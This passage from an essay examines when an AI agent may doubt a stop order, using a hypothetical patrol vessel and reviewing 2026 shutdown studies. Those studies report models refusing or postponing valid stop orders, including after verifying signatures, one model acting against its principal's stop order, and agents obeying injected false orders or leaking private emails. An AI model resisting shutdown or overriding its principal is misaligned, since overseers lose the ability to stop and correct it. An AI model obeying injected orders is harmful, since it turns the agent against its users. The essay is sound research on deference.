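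Kripke noticed a gap in Harman's answer. A quick-thinking dogmatist can avoid contrary evidence before it destroys his knowledge. The vessel would do this by switching off its radio as soon as it became sure of a threat. Bob Beddor replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it is irrational to plan to do something one can foresee will be irrational. Others allow a person to stop inquiring when further evidence would take a lot of resources to gather. That exception hardly helps the vessel, since reading a message takes almost none.

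People can also hold on to a belief without ignoring any evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty saw the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder, and each side became more confident. Kelly reports that people in such experiments usually examine unwelcome evidence more closely, and so find more of its flaws. The vessel could do this by analysing the deputy's message for an hour and accepting the scrap of radio traffic without checking it. Even if every flaw it found in the message were real, it would have tested only the evidence against its belief.

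### Judging the critic on independent grounds

Philosophers disagree about how much a person should trust their own reasoning when someone challenges it. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle called Independence, under which I should not rely on the reasoning behind a disputed belief when I decide how much weight to give someone who disagrees with me. Otherwise I could dismiss any number of experts by arguing that my belief is true and they must therefore be wrong.

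In his example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. Neither can reasonably treat their own answer as proof that the other made a mistake, and both should become much less confident in their answers.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, shows how people who favour their own answers can come to overrate their judgment. Suppose two equally good judges watch a long series of horse races, and one assumes after each disagreement that he is 70% likely to be right. He will eventually conclude that he is a much better judge than the other, although nobody has told him who won any of the races. Similarly, an agent that counted every disputed recall as a threat it had detected could build up a record of apparent success, even if nobody ever found a captor.

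Elga's rule is to set aside the disputed reasoning and ask who would probably be right in such circumstances. The circumstances may count against the other person. It is fair, for example, to discount a friend's opinion on a hot day if she can't think straight in the heat. The agent may likewise discount its commander's assurance that all is well, because a captor would make her give it. But it has no such reason to discount the deputy. Setting aside the strained voice and the radio traffic, the agent would expect an officer who had just seen the commander to know better than a distant vessel whether she was safe. A neighbour's report of armed men at the deputy's house would be a fair reason to doubt him, but his disagreement with the agent is not.

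Thomas Kelly defends the opposing view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006). He argues that when two equally able people assess the same evidence and disagree, what each should believe typically depends on who assessed it correctly. On his view, the person who did can keep their belief without thinking they are the better judge in general, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can win a particular game.

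Kelly later moderated this position. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), he imagines a mathematician who correctly proves a conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another. Each independently declares it unsound. The mathematician is right, but should still become less confident, because people who make mistakes also feel certain. On this later view, a sound first judgement counts for something but does not settle the matter, and how much it counts depends on how strong the original evidence was.

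Christensen replies that Independence tells people how to respond to one further piece of evidence, the disagreement, without requiring them to discard the original evidence. Someone who misread the original evidence still has to correct that mistake. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Independence and a revised version of it. *More Hope for Conciliationism* concludes that it is still an open question whether evidence of one's own unreliability should change one's belief about the matter in dispute.

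The vessel does not need to settle this debate. Even on Kelly's later view, the testimony of a few well-placed officers could easily outweigh its evidence, because a strained voice, a missing explanation and some radio traffic are much weaker than a mathematical proof. Both sides also discuss people who share the same evidence, whereas the deputy has seen the commander and the vessel has not. Kelly does note, in the vessel's favor, that agreement has no weight if a tyrant produced it by killing everyone who disagreed, and that a thousand people who copied their opinion from one source add little to that source. The vessel may therefore ignore a deputy who is reading from a captor's script or merely repeating what the commander told him, but only if it has some evidence that he is doing so.

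### An agent that cannot vouch for its own software

An intruder who wants the vessel to disobey recall orders might alter its software so that it sees threats that don't exist. The altered agent would find its conclusions as convincing as an unaltered agent finds its own.

Christensen describes a drug trial that resembles this case. The drug makes people bad at algebra, but they feel as clear-headed as ever. A participant with a 50% chance of having taken it should be much less confident than usual in his answer to an algebra problem, even if he took the placebo and solved the problem correctly. Someone outside the trial who works through the same problem has no reason to be less confident, because the doubt concerns only the participant's reasoning.

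In the earlier example, the vessel's detector flags 95% of coerced recalls and 5% of free ones, so an alarm is right about 66% of the time when one recall in 11 is coerced. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that an intruder has altered the software to raise an alarm after every recall. Allowing for that chance, the agent flags 95.5% of coerced recalls and 14.5% of free ones, and an alarm is right only about 40% of the time.

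The software in doubt also performs this calculation, so an intruder could alter it too. A duty officer ashore is like the person outside the drug trial. She can listen to the radio recording herself, and if it came from a source the intruder could not reach, her conclusion does not depend on the vessel's reasoning. Following Kelly's earlier view would not help the agent, since a sound agent and an altered one would both believe they had assessed the evidence correctly.

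### When suspicion is reasonable

The strongest defense of the agent is that it may be suspicious without being dogmatic. Conspiracies do happen, and London should have distrusted the messages that Huub Lauwers sent from German captivity. An agent that believed every reassurance would be just as easy to fool. If a suspicious agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and estimates realistically how people behave, contrary evidence will still weaken its suspicion.

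A confirmation changes the odds of coercion in the same way as an alarm. The agent multiplies the odds by the probability of receiving the confirmation if the commander is under threat, divided by the probability of receiving it if she is free. If the agent thinks it would receive the confirmation 90% of the time in either case, it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. That is roughly correct when the commander herself repeats the recall. But an agent that assumes plotters could arrange any message will treat every confirmation this way, so no message will lower its suspicion, even if its arithmetic is correct.

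Even that assumption can't justify the rise from 67% to 87%. If plotters could produce every reply as easily as free officers could, the replies aren't evidence either way, and the agent should stay at 67%, which means going home. To reach 87%, it has to believe that each confirmation is more likely if there is a plot than if there isn't.

If the agent treats a repeated order as evidence of coercion, it must treat silence as evidence against coercion. Suppose it starts with a 67% probability that the commander is being threatened, and thinks a threatened commander would repeat the recall 90% of the time and a free one only 60%. A repetition then raises the probability of coercion to 75%, and silence lowers it to 33%. If the agent would also have taken silence as a sign of coercion, perhaps because her captor had taken away her radio, its estimates contradict each other. The 60% estimate is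 also too low, since a free commander who wants her vessel out of a minefield would repeat the recall more often than that.

The deputy's message shows how the mistake can seem reasonable. Take 100 recalls with the same warning signs as this one:

| Situation | Number of recalls | Deputy confirms in | Confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander is free | 33 | 90% | 30 |
| A captor controls only the commander | 60 | 10%, having noticed nothing | 6 |
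| A captor controls both officers | 7 | 100% | 7 |

The deputy confirms 43 of the recalls, and 13 of those are coerced, so his message lowers the probability of coercion from 67% to 30%. It also raises the probability that he is part of a plot from 7% to 16%, so the agent is right that a wider plot is now more likely. But the agent forgets that the message raises the probability of the innocent explanation by much more.

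All of this depends on the agent's estimates. If the agent decides how likely a message was only after reading it, it can always choose estimates that let it keep its belief. It could not do this so easily if it wrote down its estimates before asking the deputy.

### A test before acting

An agent should override a recall only if it can name a message from its principal that would change its mind. If it can't, it has no way to discover that it is wrong, so it should report its suspicion of coercion and comply with the recall.

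The message does not always have to be very strong evidence. An agent that is 90% sure of a threat has odds of 9 to 1, so a message that a free commander is nearly twice as likely to send as a threatened one would bring the odds below 5 to 1. At 99%, a free commander would have to be about 20 times as likely to send the message, which could be confirmation from two officers who had each visited her separately. A free commander should also be able to arrange the evidence quickly. If the agent would accept only a visit from her in mid-ocean, the condition would be of little use to her.

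Onoda could have passed this test. When a traveller, Norio Suzuki, found him in February 1974, Onoda said he would surrender if a superior officer directly ordered him to, according to History Skills' *Hiroo Onoda*. The government found his old commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who flew to Lubang, and Onoda surrendered on 9 March. His condition was reasonable, since Taniguchi had promised to come back for him, but by then Onoda had been preying on the islanders for decades. An agent that begins to doubt an order should therefore immediately tell its principal what would change its mind.

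If the agent announces its condition to a commander in enemy hands, her captor also learns what to fake. The navy can avoid this by agreeing on the condition before the vessel sails and choosing something a captor could not easily supply, such as a report from an officer whose name he does not know. The agent should also send its condition to the duty officer, who can then tell if the agent changes it after receiving the message it asked for.

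The test does not show whether the agent's suspicion is correct. If an enemy had seized the commander, her deputy and headquarters together, no message could truthfully reassure the vessel, and an agent that obeyed a recall because it had failed the test would be obeying the enemy. A navy that expects an attack on that scale can tell the vessel beforehand to ignore recalls, as Norway told its officers to ignore orders to surrender.

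## What AI agents have done in tests when they doubted a stop order

Researchers have tested how AI agents react when they distrust a stop order. In nearly all of these tests, the agent suspects that someone other than its principal sent the order. No test was found in which the order really came from the principal and the agent had to judge whether someone had threatened the principal into giving it.

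Two studies come close to testing an agent that doubts a stop order. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a language model acts for a user who is the target of a threat. The model is instructed to give in if ignoring the threat would risk overwhelming costs to the user and the other side is likely enough to carry it out. But the user never sends it an order under threat. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) covers AI agents that threaten one another. When agents refused their approval despite a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that the threat had no bearing on their assessment. Those agents read explicit threats, whereas the patrol vessel has to infer one from a strained voice and a scrap of radio traffic.

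Tests of suspected forgery are still relevant to the vessel's decision, because in both cases the agent has an unfinished task, an order to stop and a suspicion that the order is not what it seems. Forgery is also easier to judge than coercion, because designers can give an agent a way to check who sent an order, but a signature can't show that the sender was acting freely. Agents that misjudge valid orders even when they can check them are unlikely to do better at detecting coercion. The refusal rates may not apply to suspected coercion, though, since an agent that believes its principal sent the order might be more willing to obey it.

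### A stop alert with the correct code

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, July 2026) mainly tested seven models for power-seeking, such as taking unneeded privileges or evading oversight. In each run, a model managed a Linux computer in an isolated test environment and worked through ten administration tasks in a single conversation. Each model did ten runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. The study found little power-seeking. After correction for the judge's errors, the highest estimate for any model was 5.6%.

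The researchers also sent security alerts telling the agent to abandon its task. The alerts carried a code, ALPHA-7, that appeared in the agent's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model at the start. Three models often refused:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts as social engineering. It argued that an adversary had copied the code from the system prompt, and that a real alert would have arrived as a system message, not a user message.
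- OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. It called the alerts unverified and asked for signed credentials, which did not exist in the test.
- xAI's Grok 4 called the alerts jailbreak attempts, meaning messages designed to talk a model out of its safety rules.

The other four models hardly resisted. An AI judge scored resistance from 0 to 1, and these four averaged less than 0.03, compared with 0.71 for Opus 4.6, 0.34 for GPT-5.2 and about 0.3 for Grok 4. As a control, the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to persist despite termination signals, and it scored 0.75, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 scored without that instruction.

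Some suspicion was reasonable. Anyone who had seen the system prompt could have copied the code, and the alert came through the same channel as ordinary user messages. Developers also train models to be wary of urgent messages that tell them to ignore their instructions. A careful human administrator might have called the security office before abandoning a job.

How the agents acted on their suspicion is harder to defend. Opus 4.6 treated the correct code as a sign of theft, and it would presumably have rejected a wrong code too, so no code could have helped. The imaginary vessel made the same mistake when it called headquarters' valid code stolen. Opus 4.6 did say what a genuine alert would look like, but that alert required a system message in the middle of the conversation, which Azarm and colleagues had no way to send to a Claude model. GPT-5.2 also asked for something nobody could supply.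 An agent can therefore be impossible to correct even when it names the evidence that would change its mind.

Grok 4's refusals doubled when its system prompt warned that it would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The warning gave it a reason to keep working but little evidence about whether the alert was genuine. This suggests that an agent's motive to finish its task, and not only the evidence, can make it suspicious. There were only ten runs per condition, so the effect could be partly chance.

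The study has other limits. Human reviewers checked the AI judge's verdicts on power-seeking but not on refused alerts. Every run used the same ten tasks in the same order. GPT-5.2 also exited the environment in the runs where it refused, so a refusal did not always mean the model kept working. The companies that made these models have since released newer ones.

### A stop order that the agent can verify

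Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, removed much of this ambiguity by giving agents a signature check. Their method, published in October 2026, turns a record of an agent at work into a shutdown test:

1. The software cuts the record off partway through the task.
2. It inserts a stop order in one of six wordings. One simply asks the agent to stop, one reports an emergency halt by a human overseer, and another warns that the agent has used 95% of its token budget, its allowance of text.
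3. The model under test reads the record and responds. It can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a signature check.
4. If it asks for a check, the software reports whether the trusted operator signed the order, and the model then makes its decision.

The model's instructions identify the trusted operator by a key fingerprint, and each stop order reminds the model that it can verify the order. A model counts as disobeying if it postpones stopping, refuses to stop or issues more commands for its task. The software records those commands without running them.

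Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six wordings and ten cut-off points, for 63,000 evaluations in total. Models disobeyed 0.8% of stop orders on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs), and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with software developers).

The researchers had earlier run both benchmarks without a trusted operator, a signature or a check, and collected about 300 responses per model on each. They also hid false stop orders in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The right response to these orders was to keep working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

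| Model | Disobeyed, with check | Disobeyed, without check | False orders obeyed, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

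DeepSeek V4 Pro was the exception here, disobeying slightly more often with the check. On SWE-bench, Grok 4.6 never disobeyed in either version, and the other six models disobeyed more often without the check.

The two columns on disobedience are not quite comparable, because Biyani and colleagues counted a model that neither made a decision nor did any work on its task as disobedient only in the version without the check. How often the models stopped is a fairer comparison. With the check, Fable 5 stopped 93.9% of the time instead of 77.0%, and Qwen 73.9% instead of 52.5%. The gains are smaller than the table suggests, but every model except DeepSeek stopped more often. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93.3% to 71.5%, perhaps because it had trouble with the added procedure. A fifth of its replies contained neither a valid decision nor any task work.

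The check may not explain all of these gains, because the same version also told models that they had a trusted operator and described each stop order as signed. GPT-5.6-Sol checked successfully in only 6.9% of its Terminal-Bench replies, yet it stopped 99.7% of the time. It apparently accepted the claim that the orders were signed without testing it, and a forger could make the same claim. Biyani and colleagues did not try false orders with the check available, and on both benchmarks every check that the software accepted confirmed the signature. Their results therefore show that agents refuse fewer valid orders when they have a check, but don't show whether they also obey fewer false ones.

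Newer models do not always stop more reliably. In a smaller test on 50 SWE-bench tasks, Biyani and colleagues asked 19 models simply to stop, again without a check. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 always stopped, but its Sonnet 5 disobeyed 44% of the time.

### Suspicion and refusal when a check was available

When the check was available on Terminal-Bench 2, 38.6% of the replies that disobeyed called the stop order suspicious. This was the most common reason the models gave for disobeying, but these replies made up only about 1.4% of all replies. Most of them came from Qwen, and few used the check, which could have shown whether the suspicion was correct.

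Qwen disobeyed 1.8% of orders after a successful check and 28.7% without one. Checking may not have caused the difference, because Qwen chose when to check and may have done so mainly when it was already likely to obey. But if an agent suspects forgery, can check without losing anything, and carries on without checking, it is not acting as if it is trying to find out whether the order is genuine.

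The models' suspicions also depended on the wording, even though every order was genuine. One order announced a production outage and told the agent to stop so that its resources could go to the emergency. When models disobeyed this order, they called it suspicious 71% of the time. When they disobeyed a routine scheduled shutdown, they called it suspicious only 23% of the time and more often said that their task came first. Urgency can make a real emergency message sound like a scam, just as it can make a hurried commander sound threatened.

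Some agents disobeyed even after confirming the signature. These cases made up 11.4% of the disobedience on Terminal-Bench, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 60.8% on SWE-chat. The SWE-chat cases were only about 0.8% of all replies there, and some involved agents that agreed to stop but used the command for postponing. Others disobeyed so they could finish their work. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had completed its fix but not submitted it.

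These refusals are relevant to suspected coercion because the agents had already determined who sent the order. A signature can remove doubt about the sender as an excuse for carrying on, but the agent still has an unfinished task. If it is looking for another excuse, it could question whether its principal gave the order freely.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a simulated case in which an agent doubted its principal's honesty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on a startup founder's laptop when it found evidence that he was defrauding his investors, and it told a lawyer. The founder then ordered it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors while he was away. The agent knew who had given the order and was right about the fraud, and many people would sympathise with it. It could still have refused to help him further while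 obeying his order to stop. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures like this, so the case shows that an agent may override a stop order because of what it believes about its principal, but not how often this happens.

### The trade-off between two errors

An agent that cannot check where an order came from has to rely on clues such as the order's wording, timing and location. Valid and false orders can look alike, so making the agent more suspicious will lead it to refuse more of both. In the table above, Qwen disobeyed almost half the valid orders and obeyed no false ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro disobeyed only 4% of valid orders but obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones.

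*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. For any rule the agent follows, an attacker can invent facts that would make the harmful action appropriate if they were true. So no fixed rule can block every false instruction without also blocking some legitimate ones. The agent can avoid this trade-off only by getting better evidence, for example by verifying the sender or asking the user.

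The trade-off is less severe for some models than the table suggests. All the false orders used the wording about a human overseer. When Biyani and colleagues sent that wording directly, Fable 5 disobeyed only 4% of the time. About half of its 23.0% disobedience rate came from the token-budget warning, which some models in the study treated as a reason to hurry. So when the wording was the same, Fable 5 rarely disobeyed real orders or obeyed false ones. It could use the location of the message as a clue, since an operator is unlikely to put a stop order inside a data file. Location doesn't help an agent detect a coerced order, because the order arrives by the same route as one given freely.

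Which pattern of errors is better depends on how common false orders are. Let *f* be the share of stop orders that are false. With the overseer wording, Fable 5 wrongly refuses 4% of valid orders and obeys about 3% of false ones. Gemini refuses no valid orders and obeys about 81% of false ones. If both errors are equally bad, Gemini does less harm when

0.81*f* < 0.04(1 − *f*) + 0.03*f*, or *f* < 4.9%.

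If refusing a valid order is five times as bad as obeying a false one, as in the first set of figures for the patrol, Gemini does less harm as long as fewer than about one order in five is false. These estimates are rough, since they come from about 50 valid orders and 32 false ones per model. But they show why an easily fooled agent could still be safer where false stop orders are rare and stopping does little damage.

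Obedience is more dangerous when the instruction is to do something harmful. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests and disclosed 124 email records, refusing only requests that looked overtly suspicious. They also misjudged what to refuse, as when one agent declined to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed his private email address in the process. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, found that some agents in a simulation abandoned that duty after later messages argued against it, with large differences between models.

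### What the results support

An agent that follows any plausible later message is easy to turn against its principal, and defenders of disobedience can point to these cases of mistaken obedience as examples. But the messages in these tests came from people with no authority over the agent. The agent could have resisted them by checking who sent them, or by refusing to do certain things for anyone, without judging its principal's state of mind.

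Agents in these tests disobeyed real operators because of false suspicions, which is evidence in favour of obedience. But Azarm and colleagues sent only genuine alerts, so any suspicion that an alert was fake was bound to be wrong. The results show how often agents refuse valid orders, but not how often their suspicions would be right if some orders were invalid.

In the off-switch game, an uncertain agent has a reason to consult its principal, but in the tests, agents varied in how often they sought information when they were unsure. Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 obtained a successful check in more than 80% of their Terminal-Bench replies, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek did so in fewer than a third. Designers therefore cannot assume that an agent in doubt will ask before it acts.

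Deferring even when confident should prevent mistakes like Opus 4.6's confident misreading of the alerts and the refusals after a successful check. Neither study tested models trained to have deference as their only goal or to have Thornley's preferences, so the results show that such training is needed but not that it works.

Rules fixed in advance have the most direct support, since six of the seven models stopped more often on Terminal-Bench when they had a trusted operator and a signature check. For coerced orders, the nearest equivalents would be a duress code or a second officer's approval. It is still unknown whether agents would use those more reliably than Qwen used its signature check.

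### An experiment with a threatened principal

A more decisive experiment would give agents stop orders from a simulated principal who is sometimes under threat. Every order would carry a valid signature, so an agent could not defend its refusal by claiming forgery. The researchers would know when the principal was under threat, but the agent would have only the information the patrol vessel has. The principal would sometimes sound calm under threat and sometimes sound frightened when free.

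The researchers could then change one thing at a time:

- **The value of the unfinished task.** If the evidence of a threat stays the same but the agent reports more coercion when it has more to lose by stopping, then its suspicion is partly an excuse to continue.
- **Reassurance.** A second officer who has seen the principal confirms that she is free. A sound agent should become less suspicious, and the researchers could record its estimate before and after.
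- **Other ways to respond.** Some agents could report their suspicion to a duty officer or recognise a duress code. If they then override less often and still expose most of the threats, there is little reason to let them override at all.

The test setting should also look real. Biyani and colleagues had two AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Before the stop order appeared, the average estimate was about 97% for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark, and 43% for SWE-chat, which records work with real people. The SWE-chat average rose to 79% once the order appeared. Recorded work would therefore be a better starting point than a benchmark, although a kidnapped commander might reveal the test however realistic the rest of it was.

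The main result would be the ratio of correct overrides to false alarms when threats are as rare as the navy expects. On the first set of figures for the patrol, that ratio would have to exceed five to one.
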